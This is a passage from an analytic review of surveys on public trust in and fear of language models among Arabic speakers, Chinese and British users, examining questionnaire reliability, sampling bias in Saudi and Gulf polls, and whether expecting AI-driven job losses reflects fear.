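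| Fear (0 to 30) | 12.73 | 7.07 | +5.66 |

Arabic speakers and people in China both trusted language models, expected them to benefit humankind and mostly denied fearing them. On average, Arabic speakers agreed with only one of the three statements in the fear score, the one about jobs, and people in China agreed with none.

The statement about job losses accounts for about half of each group's fear score, 6.78 of 12.73 points among Arabic speakers (53%) and 3.93 of 7.07 in China (56%). It also accounts for half of the difference between the two groups (2.85 of 5.66 points). Someone who feels no fear and is sure that language models won't destroy humankind, but is equally sure that they will cause many job losses, scores 10 for fear, which is above the Chinese average. A group can therefore look fearful on this questionnaire mainly because its members expect job losses, which they may do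 without feeling afraid.

Without the job statement, the other two statements total 5.95 out of 20 for Arabic speakers and 3.13 for people in China. The Arabic speakers still score as more fearful, but both totals are low. *The Four Artificial Intelligence Apprehension Scales* presents a newer set of questionnaires that divides apprehension about language models into implied malice, undesirability and unpredictability, so a job forecast no longer makes up a third of the score. So far the developers have tested these questionnaires only on 559 British adults.

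Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, can't explain the whole pattern in the table. If Arabic speakers were simply readier to agree, their ratings would be higher on all five questions, but they were lower for trust and benefit. Acquiescence could still inflate the difference in fear and hide part of the difference in acceptance.

Whether people use chatbots can't explain the difference either, because everyone in both samples did. How often they use them might still matter, but estimates from the Oxford survey suggest the effect would have to be very large to explain a gap this wide.

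Acceptance and fear of language models are only partly opposed. Among Arabic speakers the correlation between the two scores is −0.22, so acceptance accounts for about 5% of the variation in fear. In the Chinese sample the correlation is −0.41, and acceptance accounts for about 17%. The same pattern appears in the Ipsos polls, where many people in India and Thailand were both excited and nervous.

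### How closely each question goes with the attitude

Adding up three ratings makes sense only if they have something in common. Researchers check this with factor loadings, numbers usually between 0 and 1 that show how strongly the answers to each question are related to the attitude the questions are meant to measure. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in answers that the attitude accounts for. In the Arabic sample, "They will destroy humankind" has a loading of 0.95, so fear accounts for about 91% of the variation in answers to it. The job statement has a loading of 0.46, so fear accounts for only about 21%.

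In each cell of the table, the first figure is for language models in general and the second is for the respondent's own model.

| Statement | Arabic | British | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.68 / 0.52 | 0.87 / 0.76 | 0.84 / 0.74 |
| Benefit humankind | 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.78 |
| Personal fear | 0.72 / 0.66 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.47 / 0.46 |
| Destroy humankind | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.77 / 0.91 | 0.74 / 0.81 |
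| Job losses | 0.46 / 0.38 | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.50 / 0.49 |

The job statement is a weak marker of fear in all three samples. On each of the other four statements, the Arabic sample differs from the British one to some degree. Trust is a weaker marker of acceptance in the Arabic sample and expected benefit is a stronger one, especially for the respondent's own model. "I fear them" is a weaker marker of fear, and "destroy humankind" is a stronger one for language models in general. Barajeeh and colleagues interpret these differences as cultural. They think acceptance among Arabs depends more on expected benefits to society than on trust, and that fear depends more on existential worries. They advise people who communicate with the Arab public to address those worries directly.

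Two or three questions are limited evidence for that conclusion. Acceptance is measured by only two, trust and expected benefit, and the answers mainly determine how strongly these correlate, which is roughly the product of their loadings. For the respondent's own model, the Arabic loadings multiply to 0.52 × 0.99 ≈ 0.51, but two loadings of 0.72 would give nearly the same product. How the product splits into two loadings depends on how trust and benefit each relate to the fear questions. Those relations are weak among Arabic speakers, so the split could easily come out differently in another sample. The safer finding is that trust and expected benefit are slightly less correlated among Arabic speakers (about 0.5) than among British or Chinese users (about 0.6).

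The loading for "destroy humankind" also varies within a single country. Sindermann and colleagues gave the original AI questionnaire to a second Chinese sample of 82 people, mostly students. The statement's loading was 0.90 in that sample and 0.69 in their main Chinese sample. The loading for job losses was 0.40 in one and 0.23 in the other. The gap between Arabic speakers (0.95) and Britons (0.77) on "destroy humankind" is no bigger than the gap between the two Chinese samples, so it doesn't need a cultural explanation.

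The most unusual figure in the table is the Chinese loading for personal fear, at 0.47. The loadings imply a correlation between fearing language models and expecting them to destroy humankind of about 0.7 among Arabic speakers and Britons, but only about 0.35 in China.

One reason is probably that so many Chinese answers were at or near zero, which leaves little variation for any two questions to share. Another may be the translation. The 2021 Chinese questionnaire expressed fear with *haipa*, the everyday word for being afraid, and that statement had a loading of 0.81. AlShakhsi and colleagues used *weiju*, a more formal word that can suggest awe as well as dread. Someone may be in awe of DeepSeek without thinking it is dangerous. Nobody has tested whether the wording matters, but a new survey could easily do so by giving each word to half of its sample.

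### Reliability

Reliability is how consistently the questions behind a score agree with one another. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. Researchers often want at least 0.7. For a score with k questions, the formula is:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

If people's ratings of three statements are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the three separate variances, and alpha is 0. If people who rate one statement highly also rate the others highly, the total varies more and alpha rises. For the Chinese fear score, the three variances add up to 14.7 and the total has a variance of 23.0, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 14.7/23.0), or 0.54.

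| Alpha | Arabic | British | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of language models in general | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Fear of language models in general | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Acceptance of own model | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Fear of own model | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

The Chinese fear scores are the weakest. The detailed results show that the 0.54 belongs to fear, although the Chinese paper's abstract attributes it to acceptance. The model with two separate attitudes also fits the Chinese answers less well than the Arabic ones. On one common measure of misfit, for which AlShakhsi and colleagues set a limit of 0.08, the Chinese answers about language models in general scored 0.090 and the Arabic ones 0.014. This doesn't invalidate the Chinese fear score, but it measures something less well defined than the British one does, so a difference between the two is hard to interpret.

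The same five statements can produce a higher alpha. *The darker side of positive AI attitudes*, which used a five-point scale, reports 0.77 for both acceptance and fear of AI. Its scores can't be compared directly with the ones here, because 4 out of 5 and 4 out of 10 mean different things.

### Opinions of AI and opinions of language models

Everyone in the Arabic and Chinese samples also filled in the original questionnaire about AI, so the researchers could measure how far each person's opinions of AI and of language models overlap. They used the AI scores to predict the language-model scores. Adding self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at what they attempt, barely improved the prediction.

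| Share of variation that the AI scores account for | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of language models in general | 60.5% | 61.5% |
| Fear of language models in general | 66.0% | 56.3% |
| Acceptance of own model | 53.6% | 63.0% |
| Fear of own model | 55.9% | 61.0% |

The shares in the British sample ranged from 62.3% to 70.6%. Barajeeh and colleagues expected opinions of AI to predict opinions of language models in general better than they predicted opinions of one's own model. This was true among Arabic speakers but not in China.

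Barajeeh and colleagues conclude that the rest of the variation, between 34% and 46% in their sample, is specific to language models. This overstates how much people distinguish language models from AI in general. No questionnaire could predict all the variation in these scores, because some of it is noise, such as someone choosing 6 when they might just as well have chosen 7. Alpha gives a rough estimate of this noise, so a score with an alpha of 0.68 is about 32% noise. Subtracting the noise from the unexplained variation in each Arabic score leaves between 8% and 14% that could be specific to language models, and noise in the AI scores would account for some of that too.

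The overlap may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. Alpha tends to overestimate noise when the questions are about different things, as the job statement and "I fear them" are, so the specific part may be larger than 8% to 14%. People who see nearly identical statements several times in one sitting may also repeat their earlier ratings to be consistent, which would inflate the overlap. AlShakhsi and colleagues tried to prevent this by separating the three questionnaires, and still found about the same overlap. Overall, the people who fear AI are very largely the people who fear language models, so polls about "AI" are a decent guide to who is wary of chatbots.

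They are a worse guide to how wary people are. Both samples were more afraid of AI than of language models.

| Average rating | AI | Language models in general | Own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic speakers: I fear | 3.91 | 2.68 | 2.24 |
| Arabic speakers: will destroy humankind | 3.77 | 3.27 | 3.01 |
| Arabic speakers: will cause many job losses | 7.19 | 6.78 | 6.53 |
| Arabic speakers: fear score | 14.88 | 12.73 | 11.78 |
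| People in China: I fear | 2.47 | 1.80 | 1.88 |
| People in China: will destroy humankind | 1.49 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| People in China: will cause many job losses | 4.45 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| People in China: fear score | 8.41 | 7.07 | 6.99 |

Among Arabic speakers, the fear score was about two points lower for language models than for AI, and personal fear accounted for more than half of the difference. In China the difference was smaller, and personal fear accounted for half of it. Trust and expected benefit were nearly the same for language models and AI. The trust result agrees with the Melbourne experiment, in which people were about as willing to trust generative AI as AI in general. A poll that asks about "AI" probably gives a fair picture of trust in language models but overstates how much users fear them.

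Fear fell even less when the questions moved from language models in general to the respondent's own model. Arabic speakers' fear score fell by about one point, which is more than chance would produce in a sample of this size. The Chinese score fell by 0.08, which could easily be chance. The Chinese drop may be so small partly because the translation uses the same word for "it" and "them". Respondents in China therefore rated the same five sentences in both versions, and could learn that the subject had changed only from the instruction above the sentences.

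Even the Arabic result doesn't show that using a chatbot makes people less afraid of it. People presumably choose a model they are comfortable with, and the term "AI" also covers weapons and surveillance, which a person may reasonably fear more than a chatbot.

### How far the averages can be compared

The averages cover only people who use language models. The Oxford survey suggests that people who avoid the models are more worried, so leaving them out probably lowers the fear scores, especially in countries with many non-users.

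Some samples lean further towards committed users. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models*, surveyed 752 British users between March and August 2025. They excluded 34 of their 966 recruits for neither using their main model often nor relying on it significantly.

The researchers also didn't test measurement invariance between countries. The British and Arabic teams tested it between men and women, and the Chinese team tested it between 423 lighter and 153 heavier users. The Arabic and Chinese teams both concluded that the questionnaire passed, although in both studies at least one step worsened the fit by slightly more than the 0.010 cut-off they had set beforehand. With groups this small, passing is fairly weak evidence of invariance.

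Sindermann and colleagues tested whether the AI version worked the same way in Germany, China and Britain. The loadings were similar enough, but the intercepts were not, so the countries' average scores weren't safely comparable. The language-model version has nearly the same wording, so its scores in Britain and China may well have the same problem.

Older results for the AI version show how much scores depend on the sample. The 2021 averages below are per-question averages converted to the totals used here.

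| Answers about AI in general | People | Acceptance (0 to 20) | Fear (0 to 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, before ChatGPT | 84 | 10.4 | 15.5 |
| Germany, before ChatGPT | 461 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
| China, before ChatGPT | 413 | 13.8 | 12.7 |
| China, before ChatGPT, second sample | 82 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Arabic-speaking users | 249 | 12.8 | 14.9 |
| Chinese users | 576 | 15.2 | 8.4 |

The British row is the closest here to a British average, but it comes from 84 people, mostly students, who rated AI in general. They were less accepting and more fearful than either Chinese sample from the same period, which is consistent with the large polls.

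Average fear in the two larger Chinese samples differs by 4.3 points, two thirds of the gap between Arabic speakers and people in China in the newer surveys. Opinion in China may have warmed as people started using chatbots. But the earlier respondents were mostly students and the later ones were all language-model users from survey platforms, and either difference could have moved the average by several points. Much of a six-point gap between samples from different countries, recruited through different companies and answering in different languages, could therefore come from who was in each sample.

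Another team could remove some of this uncertainty without interviewing anyone new, by testing whether the starting points match between Arabic speakers and people in China. Barajeeh and colleagues and AlShakhsi and colleagues have both put their data on the Open Science Framework, a public archive.

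## What Arabic-speaking respondents say

The 249 Arabic speakers who rated language models for the validation study came from an international research panel, so their answers do not represent any one country. Other teams have surveyed Arabs in specific countries, mostly in Egypt or the Gulf, and some used much larger samples. Most asked about AI in general rather than language models.

### Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

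The largest source is the Melbourne study by Gillespie and colleagues. Its questions were about AI or one of its uses, not a particular language model.

| | Egypt | Saudi Arabia | UAE | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 71% | 62% | 65% | 42% |
| Think its benefits outweigh its risks | 61% | 55% | 53% | 37% |
| Think current rules and safeguards are adequate | 67% | 68% | 68% | 33% |
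| Have had some AI training | 70% | 60% | 60% | 27% |
| Benefits expected (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Concern about risks (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Hold a degree | 82% | 74% | 82% | 50% |
| Average age | 37 | 35 | 35 | 49 |

People in the three Arab countries expected much more from AI than people in Britain did, but were about as concerned about its risks. In the Ipsos polls, too, keen and wary countries differed much more in excitement than in nervousness.

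In almost every country, the top worry was either cybersecurity or the loss of human contact. Job loss came first or joint first in only five countries, including Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Most people in both countries were still willing to trust AI. Arabic speakers in the validation study similarly expected many job losses but mostly denied being afraid.

The answers about regulation are harder to believe. About two thirds of people in each of the three countries agreed that current rules and safeguards were adequate. A majority in each agreed that AI needs regulating (57% in the UAE), and a majority also agreed that there was already too much regulation of AI. India was the only other country where a majority agreed with that last statement. Someone could hold all three opinions, but fewer than half the people in each country knew of any law or policy on AI, so at least one in six must have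 called the rules adequate without knowing of any. A tendency to agree with whatever a survey states (acquiescence) would produce the same results. The trust question is less affected by this tendency, because people answered on a scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", but I would still treat a few points of the gap with Britain as doubtful.

Most residents of the UAE are foreigners, many of them from South Asia, and people could take the survey in English. The UAE's 65% may therefore reflect Indian and Pakistani professionals as much as Emiratis or other Arabs. Roughly two in five residents of Saudi Arabia are also foreigners, so of the three samples, only Egypt's can safely be treated as Arabic-speaking.

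### What the Gulf does to the income explanation

The UAE is evidence against the idea that wealth makes people wary of AI. It is about as rich per head as Britain and more than ten times as rich as Egypt, but willingness to trust AI there is 23 points higher than in Britain and only 6 points lower than in Egypt.

This counts against a simple income explanation, but across the 47 countries, richer ones are still warier on average. Moving Saudi Arabia and the UAE out of the study's emerging group, and recalculating from each country's figures, narrows the gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies only from 18 points to about 16.

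Within the region, income tracks attitudes slightly better. Egypt, the poorest of the three countries, has the highest trust. An older PwC survey of employees shows a similar pattern. According to The Week's *Why GCC countries saw sharp rise in AI optimism in 2025* (2026), 46% of respondents across the Middle East were optimistic in 2023 that AI could improve their productivity, compared with 41% in Saudi Arabia and Qatar and 39% in the UAE.

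The Week reports a dramatic reversal since 2023, citing PwC's 2025 finding that about 80% of the region's employees said AI had improved their productivity. Some of the rise is probably real, since chatbots became far more useful and common in those two years. But its size can't be determined from these figures, because people in 2023 were guessing what AI might do for them, while those in 2025 were describing what it had done.

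The article attributes the change to clear government direction, including national AI strategies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. This is plausible and fits the theory that trust in institutions makes people more favourable to AI. But it is hard to test in the Gulf, where governments promote AI, most people say they use it, training is common and the economy has grown fast, because any of these could explain favourable answers. A poll that included Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain, whose governments have promoted AI to different degrees, would separate these explanations better than another poll of Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

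### Saudi opinions of ChatGPT

*Understanding Public Awareness, Attitudes, Beliefs, and Perceptions About ChatGPT in Saudi Arabia* (Alyahya, Alwadei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the Arab surveys about a named chatbot. The researchers surveyed 1,069 people aged 20 or over in Arabic between July and September 2025, reaching them through WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram. Respondents' average age was 29, 77% had a university degree and 47% were students.

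Just over half of respondents had a favourable view of ChatGPT. The abstract puts the share at 54.6%, but the detailed results add up to 52.0%, with 31.8% neutral and about 16% negative. The paper also gives two figures, 61.3% and 58.2%, for the share who worried that others would grow too dependent on the technology. The abstract and the detailed results both put the share worried about job losses at 54%.

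People agreed with favourable and unfavourable statements at nearly the same rate:

| Statement about ChatGPT and similar models | Agree |
|---|---|
| They can have a positive impact on education | 59.9% |
| They can boost productivity | 59.6% |
| People may depend on them too much | 58.2% |
| They may cause job losses | 54.3% |
| They may give incorrect content | 54.1% |
| They may give biased content | 51.4% |
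| They could become a threat by turning intelligent or sentient | 51.2% |
| Their advantages outweigh their disadvantages | 50.7% |

These answers could reflect considered but mixed feelings, or a tendency to agree with most statements. Respondents agreed as much that a sentient machine might threaten people as that content might be biased, which is an everyday problem, and this weakly suggests the second explanation. About a third of respondents also said they were unfamiliar with ChatGPT, so some were rating something they knew only by name.

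One question avoided the problem by asking what effect ChatGPT would have on the respondent's own career. A positive effect was expected by 53.7% and a negative one by 23.4%, and the rest were unsure. Many Saudis in this sample therefore worried about job losses in general while expecting ChatGPT to help their own careers.

Their strongest doubts were about chatbots' answers. About three quarters said the lack of credible or known sources was an obstacle to using chatbots, and about 70% worried about harmful or wrong medical recommendations. *Between Trust and Risk* (Mallouhy, 2026) reports similar doubts from a much smaller survey of 115 people, run in English and Arabic from a Saudi university. Its respondents trusted AI most in education and much less in healthcare and finance.

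This may be consistent with the Melbourne result that healthcare was the most trusted use of AI in 42 of 47 countries. The Melbourne researchers described a system that doctors consult when they diagnose and treat patients. People may reasonably accept that system and refuse a chatbot that gives medical advice with no doctor involved.

### A second Saudi survey with keener users

AlDakheel, Alshehre and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia*, surveyed 330 Saudi nationals aged 13 and over in the same summer. They shared the survey link on WhatsApp, LinkedIn and X, and handed out brochures with a QR code at busy places in Riyadh. Of the 330, 93% used generative AI, and 45% of those users did so daily.

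When asked to choose the statement closest to their overall view, 64.8% of respondents picked a positive one, 30.9% a neutral one and 4.2% a negative one. Negative views were about four times as common in the survey by Alyahya and colleagues. The simplest explanation is that the two teams reached different people. In the larger survey, only 57% said they had used ChatGPT or a similar model, but 67% said they had asked ChatGPT a question. This suggests that some respondents didn't count an occasional question as use.

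Other estimates of AI use in Saudi Arabia differ just as widely. The Melbourne study found that 88% of people there used AI tools at least every few months. A national poll by the Saudi Center for Public Opinion Polling, which Alyahya and colleagues cite, put use of AI technologies at 49%. Different definitions explain some of the difference between 49% and 93%, but most of it probably comes from who answered, because people who click on a link about generative AI are more likely than others to use it and like it.

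In the survey by AlDakheel and colleagues, about half of respondents aged 18 to 22 named lack of trust as a barrier to using generative AI, compared with 16% of those aged 45 to 60, even though the young adults were among the most frequent users. Of these users, 72% rated AI's effect on the speed of their work highly, while 45% did so for its effect on their critical thinking and 44% for its effect on their confidence in decisions.

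### Why Saudi surveys disagree about jobs

Estimates of how many people in Saudi Arabia worry about jobs vary widely. Alyahya and colleagues report that the national poll found people largely unconcerned, but their own figure for worry was 54%. They also cite an earlier survey of academics and researchers in Riyadh in which 62.7% feared job losses. In the survey by AlDakheel and colleagues, the share was 35% among people with master's degrees and lower in every other education group.

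Much of the gap between 54% and the lower figures comes from how the question was asked. Alyahya's team asked people how far they agreed with a statement about job losses. AlDakheel's team asked respondents to tick their concerns on a list that included privacy, accuracy, misuse, overreliance and job displacement. Someone who thinks job losses are fairly likely will agree with the statement, but may tick only privacy and accuracy on the list because those bother them more.

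The form of the question can also change which worry comes first. Overreliance outranked job loss in both Saudi surveys about chatbots, but job loss came first or joint first in Saudi Arabia when Gillespie and colleagues asked people to rate their concern about each of 13 risks. Their respondents were also older and mostly employed, whereas nearly half of those in the larger ChatGPT survey were students, who have more reason to think about overreliance.

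Neither Saudi percentage can therefore be compared with a figure from another country unless the question had the same form. For instance, the 54% is not evidence that Saudis are more worried than Britons, although Alyahya and colleagues compare it with a British survey in which 26% of employees were concerned that AI would lead to job losses.

### Computing students in three countries

In autumn 2025, Alkhamees, Alfageeh and colleagues (2026) gave an Arabic questionnaire on trust to 202 computing students during classes at four public universities in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan. Because students in all three countries answered the same questions, the comparison avoids many of these problems. All but four students had used an AI tool. Of those who had, 93% used ChatGPT and 62% used DeepSeek.

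Students rated six statements, such as "I trust the system's output", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.11, just above the midpoint. The students used AI constantly, and 84% agreed that it improved their knowledge, but only 42% agreed that they trusted the system overall. Half disagreed that they believed the output when they were uncertain about it.

| Average trust (1 to 5) | Women | Men | All |
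|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 2.54 | 3.42 | 2.93 |
| Kuwait | 3.07 | 3.35 | 3.20 |
| Jordan | 3.20 | 3.28 | 3.24 |

Saudi students were the least trusting overall, entirely because of the women. Saudi men were the most trusting of the six groups (men and women in each of the three countries). In Kuwait and Jordan, the gap between men and women was small enough to be chance.

Alkhamees and colleagues suggest that the Saudi gap arises because men and women there attend separate classes, while the Kuwaiti and Jordanian students they surveyed learned together. That may be right, but Saudi Arabia differs from the other two countries in many ways, so the comparison isn't enough to establish it. A sceptical teacher or a harder course in the women's classes could also produce the gap. Saudi women were also more likely than Saudi men to report trouble with English when using AI (3.72 against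 3.12 on the same scale). AI tools tend to work better in English than in Arabic, so students with weaker English may get worse answers and have good reason to trust the tools less.

Among the students surveyed, 60% of Saudis and 43% of Jordanians worried that AI would replace programmers. With 77 students in each group, that difference is only just larger than chance would usually produce. In Saudi Arabia, 67% of women and 50% of men were worried, compared with 31% of women and 54% of men in Jordan.

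The students' answers also provide a small test of the income explanation. Kuwait is several times richer than Jordan, but students in the two countries trusted AI almost equally. The students are not typical of either population, but they had the same kind of education, answered in the same language and nearly all used the same chatbot, which rules out several common reasons for a difference.

### British and Arab users compared

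Two studies directly compared Arab and British respondents. Naiseh, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, asked both groups about AI in general, their competence with it, their well-being and their self-efficacy. Arab respondents reported more positive attitudes to AI, greater competence with it and higher well-being. Among British respondents, men were more positive and less negative about AI than women.

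The researchers argue that people with higher self-efficacy, or belief in their own abilities, become more competent with AI, and that this competence partly explains why they are more positive about it. It is equally possible that people who like AI use it more and so become more skilled.

The Melbourne study found a similar contrast in confidence. Middle East AI News' *Middle East workers embrace AI revolution* reports that 69% of its respondents in Egypt, 66% in Saudi Arabia and 73% in the UAE felt they had the skills and knowledge to use AI appropriately, compared with 36% in Britain. Higher competence could help to explain why Arab samples are keener on AI. But respondents rated themselves, and a group that rates itself generously on one scale will often do so on others. Such a group would be expected to score higher on attitudes, competence and well-being together. A test of what people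 know about AI, given in both languages, would help to settle this.

The other study, *Problematic Dependency on Large Language Models vs. Attitudes Towards Them* (Rizvi, Yankouskaya and colleagues, 2025), analysed answers from 526 people in Britain and 250 in Arab countries. It distinguished instrumental dependence (relying on a model to get things done) from relational dependence (relying on it for something like companionship).

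In both groups, people who accepted language models more were also more dependent on them, and fear made little difference. A campaign to increase acceptance might therefore also increase overreliance, although a survey taken at one moment can't show whether acceptance leads to dependence or the reverse.

The groups differed in how trust fitted in. Rizvi and colleagues tested whether trust changes the strength of the other links, using a model of this kind:

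dependence = a + b × acceptance + c × trust + d × (acceptance × trust)

For each extra point of acceptance, dependence rises by b + d × trust. If d is positive, acceptance goes with dependence more strongly among people who trust the model more. The researchers found this in Britain for both kinds of dependence. In the Arab sample, trust instead affected the link between fear and dependence. Fear went with lower dependence, and more strongly among people with higher trust. This may be because people who distrust a chatbot already depend on it little, so fear can't lower their dependence much further.

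This contrast is weak evidence that trust works differently in the two cultures. The acceptance score already includes a rating of trust, so multiplying acceptance by trust is close to multiplying acceptance by itself. The British result may therefore only mean that dependence rises faster at the top of the acceptance scale. The British sample was also twice as large, which makes weak effects easier to detect there. To show a cultural difference, researchers would need to put everyone in one model and test whether d differs between the groups.

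Both samples probably come from earlier validations of the language-model questionnaire. The British sample is the same size as the one in the British validation, the Arab sample has one more person than the one in the Arabic validation, and the research teams overlap. If the respondents are the same, the study adds detail about people already described and shouldn't count as a second, independent survey of Arab opinion.

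### Arabs whom the AI surveys miss

About a third of the Arab world's population lives in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. None of the surveys about AI or chatbots set out to sample Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya, Sudan, Iraq or Yemen. Their data on the Levant come mainly from 78 computing students at one Jordanian university.

The Arab region has good polls that reach poorer people, but they have mostly asked about topics other than AI, and the polls that do ask about AI mostly reach richer people. Arab Barometer, a research network that interviews randomly chosen people face to face, completed nationally representative surveys between August 2025 and May 2026 in Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco, Mauritania, Palestine, Syria and Tunisia. Its listed topics include Gaza, the economy, governance, gender norms and the environment, but not AI. The Arab Opinion Index, run by a research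 centre in Qatar, is larger, with 40,130 face-to-face interviews in 15 countries, according to The Peninsula's *Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies announces results* (2026). The index's technology report, *Social Media Use, Trust, and Surveillance in the Arab Region*, covers social media, misinformation and surveillance.

Small online polls fill the gap poorly. Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank in Cairo, ran one in November 2025 about foreign AI models and Arab identity, using social media and emailed forms. It found that 73% thought AI models influence Arab values and 82% wanted a model developed by Arabs. The centre warns that the results are not representative and gives no sample size, but every percentage it published is consistent with a sample of 22 people. The subject still deserves a proper survey, because general questions about trusting "AI" don't measure whether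 people think a chatbot understands their language and culture. Some of the Saudis who wrote comments for AlDakheel and colleagues also asked for tools designed for Arabic first.

A rough calculation for Egypt shows how much the missing people might matter. Suppose that a fifth of Egyptian adults have degrees, and that the share willing to trust AI is 20 points higher among graduates than among other Egyptians. In the Melbourne sample, 82% had degrees and 71% were willing to trust AI, which would imply about 75% among graduates and 55% among everyone else. The national figure would then be about 59%, 12 points lower but still well above Britain's 42%. Egypt would fall to the British level only if the gap between graduates and other Egyptians were about 47 points. Even in Greece, the gap in concern between people who were online almost constantly and everyone else was only 32 points.

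A better sample would probably still show that Egyptians are more willing than Britons to trust AI, though by a smaller margin. No such estimate is possible for Yemen or Sudan, where war and poverty have kept many people offline and there is no survey to correct. The opinions of most Arabic speakers outside Egypt and the Gulf about language models are unknown.

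## Whether expecting job losses means fearing AI

In the Arab surveys, many people expected AI to destroy jobs but still trusted it, or said they were not afraid of it. News reports usually treat expecting job losses as a sign of fear, and the five-item questionnaire used in Britain, the Arab world and China counts it towards the fear score. Whether this is reasonable depends a lot on whose jobs people have in mind.

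### Four beliefs about jobs

People may believe that AI will change how they do their job, replace that job, shrink employment in their country, or make the job market better or worse. Headlines often merge these beliefs, but some are much more common than others. In the 2026 Ipsos poll, an average of 62% across 32 countries expected AI to change their job, and 35% expected it to replace their job within five years. More people expected AI to make the job market worse (40%) than better (29%).

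At least 27% must therefore have expected AI to change their job without replacing it. Most of the 35% who expected to be replaced were not very sure of it. Stanford HAI reports that in the 2024 and 2025 Ipsos polls, about 36% thought replacement was likely, but only 11% called it "very likely".

People can also expect AI both to create jobs and to destroy them. Ipsos iSay's *Is Your Boss an Algorithm?* (2026) reports that 67% of respondents expected AI to cause widespread job losses in their country in 2026. Malay Mail (2026), citing an Ipsos survey about the year ahead, reports that people worldwide were almost evenly split on whether AI would bring more job opportunities. If both figures come from the same survey, some people must have expected both widespread job losses and more job opportunities.

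Latin America shows what happens when pollsters move between these beliefs. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Will AI Take My Job?*, analysed answers from 48,403 people in 16 countries to the Latinobarómetro, a regional opinion survey. The question was slightly different each time:

| Year | What people agreed or disagreed with |
|---|---|
| 2017 | AI and robots will destroy more jobs than they create |
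| 2018 | Robots will take my job or a family member's |
| 2020 | Robots will take away my workplace within ten years |
| 2023 | Robots will take my job within ten years |

Across all four years, 63% agreed. In 2018 the figure was 84%, and Cremaschi and colleagues think the question's mention of family members may have raised it. Nobody strongly disagreed that year, which is implausible in so large a sample and suggests that the answer options or the coding also differed. The researchers treat the four questions as equivalent, but the first is about the whole economy and the others are about the respondent's household or own job. The apparent peak in fear in 2018 may therefore have little to do with changes in opinion.

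### Workers who expect to lose their jobs and like AI anyway

In the 2026 Ipsos poll, the people who most often expected AI to replace them lived in some of the countries keenest on AI.

| Country | Expect AI to replace their job within five years | Opinion of AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 64% | 77% excited |
| Malaysia | 60% | 71% excited |
| India | 58% | 79% excited |
| China | 52% | 85% see more benefits than drawbacks |
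| Germany | 16% | 37% see more benefits than drawbacks |

An even smaller share of people expected to lose their jobs in Sweden (15%) and the Netherlands (14%) than in Germany, yet people in all three countries are far less excited about AI than people in the four Asian countries. If expecting to lose one's job made people dislike AI, people in the Asian countries would be less excited about it than people in the European ones.

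A poll about worry had similar results. The Star's *South-East Asians are very worried about AI* (2026) describes a survey of more than 60,000 people in 61 countries, in which 36% were worried that AI could replace their own job and 46% were not. The middle column below is the share who were worried minus the share who were not.

| Country | Net worry about own job, 2026 | Excited by AI products (Ipsos) |
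|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | +36 | 80% (2025) |
| Malaysia | +9 | 71% (2026) |
| Thailand | +2 | 77% (2026) |
| Australia | −21 | 36% (2026) |
| Japan | −23 | 46% (2025) |

Again, people are more excited about AI in the countries where more people worry about their jobs. Thailand also shows that people can expect AI to replace them without worrying about it. A net score of +2 means that at most 51% of Thais were worried. If the two samples were comparable, at least 13% of Thais expected to be replaced and weren't worried.

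A poll of South-East Asian workers by the research firm Milieu Insight found a similar pattern. Thailand4's *SEA Workers Fear AI Over-Dependence More Than Job Loss* reports that 33% of workers in Thailand and Malaysia named job loss as a concern, while 55% and 49% respectively named becoming too dependent on AI. The article is a press release, and asking workers to choose from a list of concerns may understate their worry about jobs, as it probably did in Saudi Arabia.

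The Philippines had the highest net worry score in South-East Asia, at +61, and the most worry about jobs of the 29 countries in the study by Bautista and colleagues.

Beliefs about the country's jobs follow the opposite pattern. Pew found that people in high-income countries more often expect fewer jobs. *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, by researchers at the University of Vienna and LMU Munich, reports something similar within Europe, where the belief that AI replaces more human labour than it creates is especially common in economically developed countries. So people tend to like AI more in countries where more of them expect to lose their own jobs, and tend to be warier of it where more of them expect the country to lose jobs.

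### Why people might expect replacement and still be keen

People who expect AI to replace their job may also expect to find a better one. This fits Malaysia, where 60% expected AI to replace their job and Malay Mail reports that 67% expected it to bring more job opportunities in 2026. Stanford HAI finds that people in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore were also more positive than most about AI's effect on their own jobs and the job market. Someone who already plans to change jobs within five years may not mind losing their current one much.

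People who like AI for any reason will probably also expect it to be good for the job market, which weakens this evidence. Pollsters could check for this by asking people who expect to be replaced what they think they will do next and whether it will pay better.

The second possibility is that people in these countries, or at least those who answer online polls, do different work. Ipsos's well-off Indian respondents, for example, are more likely than other Indians to do office work that chatbots can help with. British data show why this could matter. In April 2026 the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 people for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Among workers, 45% of graduates and 34% of non-graduates were worried about AI replacing their job, while 41% of graduates and 28% of non-graduates were excited about AI making their job easier or more interesting. Graduates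 were both more worried and more excited, as Thais and Malaysians are.

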